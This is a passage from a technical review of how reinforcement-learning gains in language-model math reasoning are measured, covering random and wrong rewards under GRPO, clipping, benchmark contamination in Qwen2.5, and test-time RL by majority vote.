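
Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, made the comparison that the audit lacked, testing released checkpoints and their base models with the same formats, temperatures and numbers of tries on 300 problems from each of two mathematics sets. The trained model scored 1.7 to 14.7 points higher in all four combinations of model and problem set. When both models used the base model's prompt, the gain was 41% to 50% as large as when each used its own format, so format explained about half of the improvement in these models.

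The smallest of the four gains is 5 problems out of 300. At least 11 problems changed from wrong to right, so at least 6 changed from right to wrong, and a net gain of 5 among 17 or more changed problems could easily be chance. The largest gain, 44 problems, is too large to be chance. The base model could already solve every newly solved problem within 200 tries, so RL made correct answers more likely on the first attempt without expanding the set of problems the model could solve.

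*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) shows why matched scoring is not enough. Fetanat trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored the same saved answers with five methods, including exact matching and two language-model judges. On 1,819 problems from MATH-500 and GSM8K, pass@32 rose by 28 to 33 points under all five methods. Their estimates for any one checkpoint differed by at most 1.1 points, so the choice of scorer hardly affected the result.

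The baseline in that study is still surprisingly low. Under the five scoring methods, the untrained model solved 61% to 65% of the problems at least once in 32 tries. With a single try, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1% for the same model on MATH-500, and Chang and colleagues measured about 92% on GSM8K under the lenient reader. Weighted by the number of problems, those figures average about 88%, and 32 tries should raise the score further. Something in how Fetanat generated the untrained model's answers, such as the template or a length limit, probably lowered the baseline. All five methods were applied to the same answers, so their agreement could not reveal this.

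Fetanat also trained the model on programming problems and found faults in the study's own test program. The program defined the checking function for one benchmark but never called it, so code could pass without being tested. Fetanat withheld the affected scores and dropped the models trained on the faulty rewards. The remaining scores came from two language-model judges. Both rated the untrained model above 95%, which left room for a gain of less than 5 points. The measured gains were 0.2 to 1.4 points, too small to establish an improvement without error bars.

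Re-evaluating a released checkpoint tests only one training run, however many answers researchers sample from it. Xu and colleagues repeated two self-training methods with three training seeds each. Training a model on its own solutions that reach the correct answer raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points. Training on the majority answer changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. On the same 175 problems, the first majority-answer model learned 20 and forgot 11, while the other two forgot more than they learned. A paper that reported only the first run would have recorded a gain, and sampling more answers from that checkpoint would not have shown that the other two seeds lost accuracy.

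## Random and wrong rewards that raise scores

A fair baseline and several training seeds can show that a score rose after training, but not that the model learned anything from the rewards. Repeating the training with rewards that contain no information about which answers are right can test this. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and rewards decided by a coin toss raised it by 21.4. Random rewards mostly failed to raise the scores of models outside the Qwen family. Several research groups have since proposed explanations, but their experiments partly contradict one another.

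### Five rewards on ten models

Shao and colleagues trained each model with GRPO on DeepScaleR for 300 steps and changed only the reward rule. The table gives the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4%.

| Reward | A solution earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
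| Wrong answer | its answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with anything in it | 13.8 |

Checkpoint selection can't explain these gains, because the scores come from the final step, smoothed over ten steps. The stopping point still mattered for the format reward, whose gain reached 22.0 points at step 150 and then shrank.

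The low baseline explains much more of the gain. The random-reward gain shrinks to about 7 points when measured from the baseline of about 64% that Chandak and colleagues prefer. In Spurious Rewards, a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's score almost as much as random rewards did. Most of the gain from random rewards was therefore possible without training.

On AIME 2024, the format, wrong-answer and random rewards each added about 10 points, while rewarding correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the rewards other than correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

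The other models included general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. Every reward except the random one clearly helped the general-purpose Qwen models. The OLMo models' scores stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and rose significantly only with correct ones. The Llama models' scores mostly stayed flat or fell.

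Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only Wang and colleagues' wind-pressure problem, using its usual answer key. The model gained 26.0 points, 4.6 more than when it trained on the full training set with rewards set by coin toss. This suggests that much of a one-example gain on this model doesn't depend on the example's answer. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two runs used different problems and Shao and colleagues left out the entropy term that Wang and colleagues found helpful.

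### How a coin toss can move a model

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, so random rewards penalise some solutions and reinforce others. If most of the rewarded solutions are right, so are most of the penalised ones, and on average the two effects cancel. Random rewards therefore don't work just because most of the rewarded solutions happen to be right.

Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote the solution. Without clipping, the update follows the gradient of $\rho A$, where $A$ is the solution's advantage. A coin toss makes $A$ independent of the solution, so the expected update is

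$$\operatorname{E}[A\,\nabla\rho]=\operatorname{E}[A]\operatorname{E}[\nabla\rho]=0.$$

Clipping changes this. GRPO maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A$, where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest limit. There are three cases:

- If $\rho$ is above 1.2, solutions with a positive advantage no longer contribute. Only penalised solutions do, and they push the token's probability down.
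- If $\rho$ is below 0.8, penalised solutions no longer contribute. Only rewarded solutions do, and they push the probability up.
- Between the limits, both kinds contribute and cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues combine the cases into an expected update of

$$\mu\operatorname{E}[s(\rho)\,\nabla\rho],\qquad s(\rho)=\begin{cases}+1&\rho<0.8\\0&0.8\le\rho\le1.2\\-1&\rho>1.2\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. For 16 fair coin tosses, $\mu$ is about 0.48.

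This force pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, but the limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so nothing pulls it back as it rises. A token with a probability of 0.02 is pulled back once it passes 0.024. Probability therefore tends to move towards tokens that were already likely. The limits also move as the model changes, because each new batch of solutions starts from the latest version.

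Clipping matters only because the model takes several updates per batch. In this setup, each batch has 1,024 solutions (16 for each of 64 problems), and the model updates after every 128. All the ratios equal 1 at the first of the eight updates, so clipping can affect only the other seven.

Random rewards given with a probability of 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% all eventually raised MATH-500 scores by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing a reward, so on average about one of the 64 problems in a batch contributes to the update. A reward probability of zero left the model unchanged because every advantage was then zero.

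#### Runs without clipping

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways. None gave a reliable gain over 650 steps, but this is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Two of the ways changed the batch sizes so that the model updated once per batch. This cut the number of updates to an eighth, which may be why those runs stayed near their starting point. The third removed clipping from the code and produced very unstable runs, some of which reached high accuracy.

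Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment on the same model and found nearly the opposite. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes declined. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution.

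The calculation is inconclusive, because the unclipped part averages to zero over many coin tosses and clipping's part may not. Random errors grow with the square root of the number of solutions, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise in each solution would exceed the accumulated noise after about $17^2\approx290$ solutions, and a single training step uses more than a thousand. The repeated runs are better evidence. Both groups saw gains in some runs without clipping, so clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though it may make one more or less likely.

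Shao and colleagues nevertheless revised their abstract in February 2026 to present clipping as the explanation, after leaving the mechanism to future work in the first version. They added that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### The habit of writing code

Favouring a model's likely behaviour raises its score only if that behaviour also works better than the alternatives. Shao and colleagues studied one such behaviour, writing Python code, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 solutions contained code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

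If both accuracies had stayed the same, the new mix would have scored

$$0.956\times60.9+0.044\times28.0=59.5\%,$$

a gain of 10 points. The change of habit would then account for about half of the 21.4 points. Even that assumes that code works as well on the problems where the model used to avoid it.

Differences in the habit of writing code could explain why other models respond differently. The Llama models Shao and colleagues examined wrote almost no code, so training had no such habit to strengthen. An instruction-tuned OLMo model wrote code in 98.0% of its solutions, but was right 21.0% of the time with code and 40.0% without. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was also less accurate with code, and 93.9% of its gain came from problems where training led it to stop using code.

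Shao and colleagues then changed the habit directly by rewarding any solution that contained the word "python". This brought the share of such solutions above 99% within 20 steps and raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models, but had limited effect on other models. When they instead withheld rewards from solutions with Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-answer reward still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, although the gains on AMC and AIME shrank. Writing code is therefore not the only way to raise scores. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another, which fits the repeated text that Wang and colleagues found in untrained models' answers.

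### Contamination of Qwen2.5

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that training made the model recall benchmark problems it had already seen. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models reproduced the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
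|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The version of LiveMathBench used here is a collection of mathematics problems from May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5. The contrast between old and new sets is hard to explain without contamination. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the opening words of a question about how many integers $n$ greater than 1 have a certain property. It supplied the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

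The test results depend on how much of each problem the prompt includes. Given the first 80%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama each reproduced the endings of 5% of LiveMathBench problems, probably because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reproduced the endings of 39.2% of MATH-500 problems, while Llama reproduced 0.6%.

Wu and colleagues also found that, given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 2.4%. This doesn't establish that Qwen memorised the answers, because it could have restored the full problems and then solved them. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in common benchmark problems change, which it couldn't do from memorised answers alone. But it stops writing code when they retell a problem as a different story. Its use of code may therefore depend on familiar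 wording even where its answers aren't memorised.

Contamination doesn't easily explain the results on Minerva. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored only one of Minerva's 272 problems, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) names Minerva and MATH-500 as the sets whose scores changed most under spurious rewards. Either the model had seen the Minerva problems in other wording, which the restoration test would miss, or a large gain doesn't require contamination.

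#### Newly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, so that no model could have seen the test problems. Each expression uses 1 to 20 operations to combine whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems from the resulting dataset, RandomCalculation, and kept 300 for validation. They did the same with ten-step problems.

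Correct rewards steadily raised performance until it exceeded the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced marginal gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding every answer except the right one quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards do not work without contamination.

The experiment also changes several other things:

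- **The skill.** Long decimal calculations need precision at every step, whereas MATH-500 problems mostly require choosing a method. A habit that helps with one need not help with the other.
- **The training problems.** The MATH-500 experiments trained on DeepScaleR and tested on a different set. These runs trained and tested on arithmetic.
- **The reward.** Many answers have ten or more decimals, so an exact check would almost never give a reward. Wu and colleagues used a graded one instead.

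For an answer $a$ and a true value $b$, the graded reward is

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 6,490.42, an answer of 6,490 earns 0.79, 6,500 earns 0.50 and 7,000 earns 0.46. The training curves show this reward instead of accuracy. A model can therefore improve on them by rounding better, without solving any more problems.

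RandomCalculation shows that random rewards don't help on every task, but it can't isolate the effect of contamination. A more direct test would compare the gains of the model that Shao and colleagues trained with random rewards on MATH-500 and on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. The closest existing comparison is AIME, where the gain was about 10 points on the 2024 contest and much smaller on the 2025 contest. But 10 points is only three problems, and the 2025 contest was also harder for these models.

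Wu and colleagues offer a further sign of recall, the overlap between the model's wording before and after training, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both kinds of arithmetic. But correct rewards gave almost the same results, 0.56 and about 0.2. The overlap may simply be higher for ordinary mathematical prose than for long strings of digits.

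Like the other group, they propose clipping as a possible mechanism, but they disagree about what it amplifies. They argue that memorised answers have high probabilities from the start, so clipping doesn't limit their increase, while tokens in ten-step arithmetic typically have probabilities near 0.5 and stay between the clipping limits. A well-practised method could also have a high probability.

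#### Signs of recall inside the model

To look for recall, Yan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. During training with wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, perplexity rose on both. Qwen's pattern is consistent with a model that increasingly links familiar questions directly to their answers.

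Yan and colleagues then copied the trained model's internal activity into the untrained model, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the trained model's accuracy. In Qwen, copying the feed-forward parts of layers up to 20 restored much of it, but the effect dropped suddenly at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the result. Strengthening or weakening particular units raised or lowered the model's scores on contaminated problems.

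The interventions are good evidence that these layers help cause the gain. It is less clear whether the layers retrieve answers or switch on a useful method. Llama showed no such pattern, but it hadn't improved under spurious rewards, so there was little accuracy to restore. A better control would be a model that improves on problems it has never seen.

Yan and colleagues also count a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what they set out to show, and some problems will change from wrong to right by chance. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as clean, the model still improved slightly, mostly on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest that better formatting and existing skills explain this smaller gain.

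### Model strength and entropy

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to how good the model already is. In their runs, clipping lowered entropy, meaning that the model's probability became concentrated on fewer outputs. This raises scores if the model's most probable answers are usually right, and lowers them if they are usually wrong.

Lower entropy can't fully explain the gains, because entropy rose in the unclipped runs that improved. Chen and colleagues show that coin-toss rewards affect entropy even without clipping, because only the first-order effects cancel. For a model choosing between two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below 82.4%, and rises if the probability is higher.

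To explain why strong models benefit more, they compare random rewards with correct ones. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ solutions in a group are right. They calculate how much total advantage the right solutions lose when coin tosses replace correct rewards, before dividing by the standard deviation. The expected loss is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 solutions, this loss is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are. Chen and colleagues infer that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. But the formula is symmetric, so a model with two right solutions also loses 1.75. The loss also equals the right solutions' total advantage under correct rewards, $n(G-n)/G$, so under random rewards their advantage averages zero however strong the model is. The formula may help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they would improve.

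In experiments without clipping, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training collapsed around step 150. A run with clipping made similar gains and did not collapse. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not match these gains. On harder training problems from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving, while the distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B both improved early in training.

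These results show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen2.5-Math, but they don't exclude contamination. Chen and colleagues report that the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, and QwQ-32B comes from the Qwen team. Solutions were also capped at 8,192 tokens, so a distilled model that writes long solutions could score higher simply by finishing sooner.

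### Random rewards on synthetic problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that contamination is not a complete explanation. They generated new arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K and trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points of its original training. The model couldn't have memorised the answers because the problems were new.

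At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards then added 79.5 points on average, and training with random rewards added 4.3. The next version had trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text and solved 13.5% of the problems before training with rewards. Random rewards added 26.8 points on average to that version's score.

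The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they began. The gain also did not persist as the original training continued. Over twelve later versions, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' explanation by training both versions on the same stored solutions with the same coin tosses. They ran each combination 16 times.

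| Model that wrote the solutions | Average gain of the earlier version | Average gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

In each row, both versions received rewards for the same right and wrong solutions, so the number of right solutions can't explain why the later version gained more. Something about the model must also matter.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after four hash signs. The best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no evaluation exceeded 23%.

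A model trained on questions made of random tokens could learn to follow the instruction, write out its working and put the number in the right place, but it couldn't learn arithmetic or recall a solution from them. Mao and colleagues accept that the gain may be superficial in this way. Scoring the same answers leniently, as Chang and colleagues did for GSM8K, would show how much of the gain comes from where the model puts the answer.

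Random rewards don't always help even within the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty rewards and summarise random errors by the quantity

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the chance of rewarding a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance of rejecting a right one. Correct rewards have $J=1$ and a fair coin has $J=0$, at which theory predicts aimless drift. In one experiment that they tabulate, by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the training questions had reversed rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing.

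### Telling the accounts apart

The explanations are compatible in principle. Clipping or chance could push a model towards its existing habits, which could include recalling solutions, writing code and finishing with a readable answer. How much each contributes is an open question, but the explanations predict different results.

| Account | Result it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Gains disappear without clipping when the number of updates stays the same | Conflicting, with large differences between seeds |
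| Code habit | Gains disappear when the model can't use code | True for the format reward, not for the wrong-answer reward on MATH-500 |
| Contamination | Gains appear on old problems and not on new ones of equal difficulty | AIME and LiveMathBench fit; Minerva and synthetic word problems don't |
| Model strength | Gains depend on how often the model is already right | Stronger models often gain more, but not for the reason proposed |
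| Answer format | Gains disappear under lenient scoring and a good prompt | The meaningless prompt closes most of the gap on MATH-500 |

One experiment could test most of these at once. It would train a single model with and without clipping, using the same number of updates and at least ten seeds, and evaluate every run on old problems and on new ones matched for difficulty. Scoring the same answers strictly and leniently would show the effect of format. The seeds are essential because results can vary widely between runs. Four of Mao and colleagues' eight runs succeeded and four failed, so their final scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points. The average of the eight has a standard error of about 10 points, so two small sets of runs could easily support opposite conclusions.

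### A random-reward run as a control

Whatever the reason random rewards raise scores, a researcher can use them to measure what training does without correct feedback. The control run uses the same model, problems, prompts and number of steps as the main run, but assigns rewards by coin toss instead of checking answers. Subtracting the control's gain from the main run's gain leaves the part that depends on correct feedback. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that part is $29.1-21.4=7.7$ points.

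Subtracting the control's gain removes the part of the improvement that comes from better formatting, shifts towards existing habits, and recall that any training would bring out. It can also remove selection bias if the researcher saves the same number of checkpoints from both runs and chooses among them by the same rule. For example, picking the best of 100 equally good checkpoints on 30 AIME problems adds about 5 points to either run's score, and these cancel in the subtraction. Also reporting the control's score at a fixed step shows roughly how much of its gain came from selection.

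Selection also changes what the random-reward control means. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, as long as correctness isn't used to stop training or choose among runs. Choosing the best of 32 runs by test score breaks this condition and can give the chosen model up to 5 bits about the test answers.

The subtraction has limits:

- Random rewards work more slowly. At step 150, the gap between correct and random rewards was 13.2 points, compared with 7.7 at the end. A control that stops too early makes the correct rewards look better.
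- The control can harm the model. If it loses 11.8 points, as one of Mao and colleagues' OLMo versions did on average, a method that changed nothing would appear to gain 11.8. Researchers should therefore report the gain over the untrained model too.
- Correct rewards may bring out more memorised answers than coin tosses do. The control removes only the recall that both runs share, so it can't replace a test on new problems.
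- A noisier training curve has a more inflated peak, so selection bias cancels fully only if the two curves are about equally noisy.

The subject of the training problems also matters. According to Mao and colleagues, Clay and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics, but when it trained on general chat prompts, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. The control for few-example RL should therefore use the same one or few problems as the main run. The random-reward experiments described here all used larger training sets, so we can't assume the same gains in few-example RL.

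### Contamination and evaluation reuse

Contamination and evaluation reuse both make gains look larger on old benchmarks than on new ones, but either can happen without the other. Contamination can distort even a single evaluation, and reuse can inflate results on problems the model never saw in training.

Reuse and contamination also need different remedies. A holdout of old problems that nobody consulted during development corrects for reuse, but the model may have memorised those problems too. Problems written after the model's training data ended avoid contamination, but they stop protecting against reuse as soon as researchers use them to choose checkpoints.

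The full MATH test set can distinguish reuse from contamination, because its 4,500 problems outside MATH-500 have been public for just as long. If no problem from the full set was in the RL training data and nobody used the 4,500 to make choices, a larger gain on MATH-500 than on the 4,500 would point to reuse, after allowing for any difference in difficulty. An equal gain on both sets but a smaller one on new problems of the same kind would point to contamination.

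## Training on the test questions themselves

Test-time reinforcement learning deliberately trains a model on the test questions, but without their answers, whereas contamination is usually accidental. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *TTRL* and used it to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. Whether such a gain extends beyond those 30 questions depends on how much RL fits individual problems, which several later experiments have measured.

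### Voting in place of an answer key

For each test question, training works as follows.

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts their final answers.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. Of the 64 solutions, 32 go into training. Each earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. GRPO updates the model, and the next pass over the questions holds a new vote.

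Zuo and colleagues trained the model separately on each benchmark and then scored it on the same questions. Training ran for 80 passes on AIME 2024, 30 on AMC and 10 on MATH-500.

The table works through an invented question whose correct answer is 12, with eight solutions instead of 64.

| Answers | Winner | Rewards that match the answer key | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 5, 9, 30 | 12 | 8 of 8 | Makes 12 more likely, as the key would |
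| 7, 7, 7, 12, 12, 5, 9, 30 | 7 | 3 of 8 | Makes 7 more likely and 12 less likely |
| 7, 7, 5, 9, 30, 41, 2, 18 | 7 | 6 of 8 | Makes 7 more likely |

When wrong answers are scattered, most rewards are right even if the vote is wrong, because most wrong solutions differ from the vote and still earn 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why training works on AIME 2024, where the vote was initially right on only 37% of questions but 92% of rewards were right.

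Even if 92% of the rewards were correct, many of the rewarded solutions could have been wrong. In the last row, every solution is wrong, so an answer key would have no effect on training, but the vote gives the two solutions that end in 7 an advantage of 1.73, and the model learns a wrong answer. On AIME 2024, the most common answer made up 16.6% of the untrained model's predictions, so the vote would reward only about that share of its solutions. If 8% of all rewards were wrong, that could include up to about half of the rewarded solutions.

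*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most common answer is not always correct, especially on complex problems. A popular wrong answer can then gain votes with every round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this by checking answers with an external tool. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a formal account of when majority votes are reliable.

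### The reported gains

The table shows scores before and after training for four of the models that Zuo and colleagues tested. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
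| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some of these baselines are low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which would cut its gain on that benchmark from 37 points to 19. Zuo and colleagues' results by difficulty level are further evidence that the smaller Qwen model often fails to finish its answers. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them, and its answers averaged 624 tokens.

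On MATH-500, training on answers chosen by vote did almost as well as training on the true answers to the same questions. Zuo and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes are good labels. But Shao and colleagues also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 with random rewards, so a control run with random rewards is needed to show how much the votes contribute.

### Adapting to these questions or improving on new ones

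Suppose a model gives the correct answer half the time on six questions and a tenth of the time on four others. Its average is 34%. If its most common answer is correct on the six and wrong on the four, training by majority vote can push the model to give that answer every time. It then scores 60% on these ten questions, but its accuracy on new questions may not have changed.

The gain is real for someone who only needs answers to those ten questions. But if the score is meant to estimate population accuracy, it is no longer a holdout score, even though the model never saw the answer key. The key can also influence the result indirectly, because anyone who picks settings by test accuracy uses the answers. Zuo and colleagues show temperature and batch-size settings that failed on AIME 2024, the contest behind their headline result.

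The gains seem to come from more than learning to repeat the initial majority answers. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended with an average score more than 20 points above the accuracy of those answers. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each benchmark and tested it on the others, where its scores rose substantially. But learning to finish an answer would help on every benchmark, so the improvement on the others doesn't establish better mathematical reasoning.

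For a more direct comparison, Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained eleven models on half of MATH-500, using one labelled problem followed by majority voting, and tested them on both halves. Scores on the unseen half were only slightly lower. Each half has 250 questions, which gives a score a standard error of up to 3.2 points, so the test could miss a small advantage on the trained questions. The results do rule out the possibility that most of the gain applies only to those questions.

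### When the model's own votes mislead it

Unsupervised RLVR is RLVR that computes its rewards without human-supplied answers. The reward may be agreement among the model's solutions, as in majority voting, or the model's confidence in what it wrote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that such rewards tend to strengthen the model's initial preferences. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new probability would be

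$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Each vote thus multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. A real update produces only part of this increase, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 if it keeps rising and the same answer keeps winning. The theorem assumes a fixed winner, but training on one question can change which answer wins on another. Such changes may explain why Zuo and colleagues' model ended so far above its initial majority accuracy.

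He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on about 17,000 problems. At first the model did as well on AIME and AMC as one trained with correct answers. Later its accuracy fell, even as its solutions increasingly agreed with one another. The most stable settings they found only delayed this collapse to about step 1,000.

In runs of 600 steps each, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. The pattern held across three seeds for the sets of 32 and 512. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable and improved scores on both AMC and AIME 2024.

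#### The six-problem experiment

He and colleagues also trained the model on single MATH-500 problems, using its own confidence as the reward. In 25 such runs, the model's most probable answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the other 22, training only made the model more certain of that answer, whether it was right or wrong.

They then chose six problems on which the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong, and trained the model on each separately. They tested each run on two other problems, numbered 76 and 131. The model got both wrong before training and right by the end, even though training had reinforced wrong answers. He and colleagues conclude that strengthening preferences can help on new problems where the model's confidence is a good guide to correctness.

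The choice of test problems weakens this result. Problems 76 and 131 are the two that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs, so He and colleagues already knew that this kind of training could correct them. Testing on the rest of MATH-500 would show how often this happens. A broader experiment does support the result. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems selected because a wrong answer had received more than 40% of 64 votes, and AIME 2024 and AMC scores still improved. Correct labels can't explain that gain, since almost all the labels were wrong. As with Wang and colleagues' misleading answer key, the model may simply have learned to finish its solutions.

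### The Oracle Performance Gap

If RL memorised its training problems, a model trained on the test questions with their true answers should beat one trained on other problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, made this comparison on four benchmarks. They trained one copy of each model on the benchmark's training split and another, the oracle, on its test split, and scored both on the test split. If $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ are the two scores, the Oracle Performance Gap is

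$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}.$$

The table gives the results for two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, averaged over ten evaluations. HeadQA consists of questions from Spanish medical exams.

| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0.00% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
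| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 1.07% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.77% |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 55.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 0.49% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

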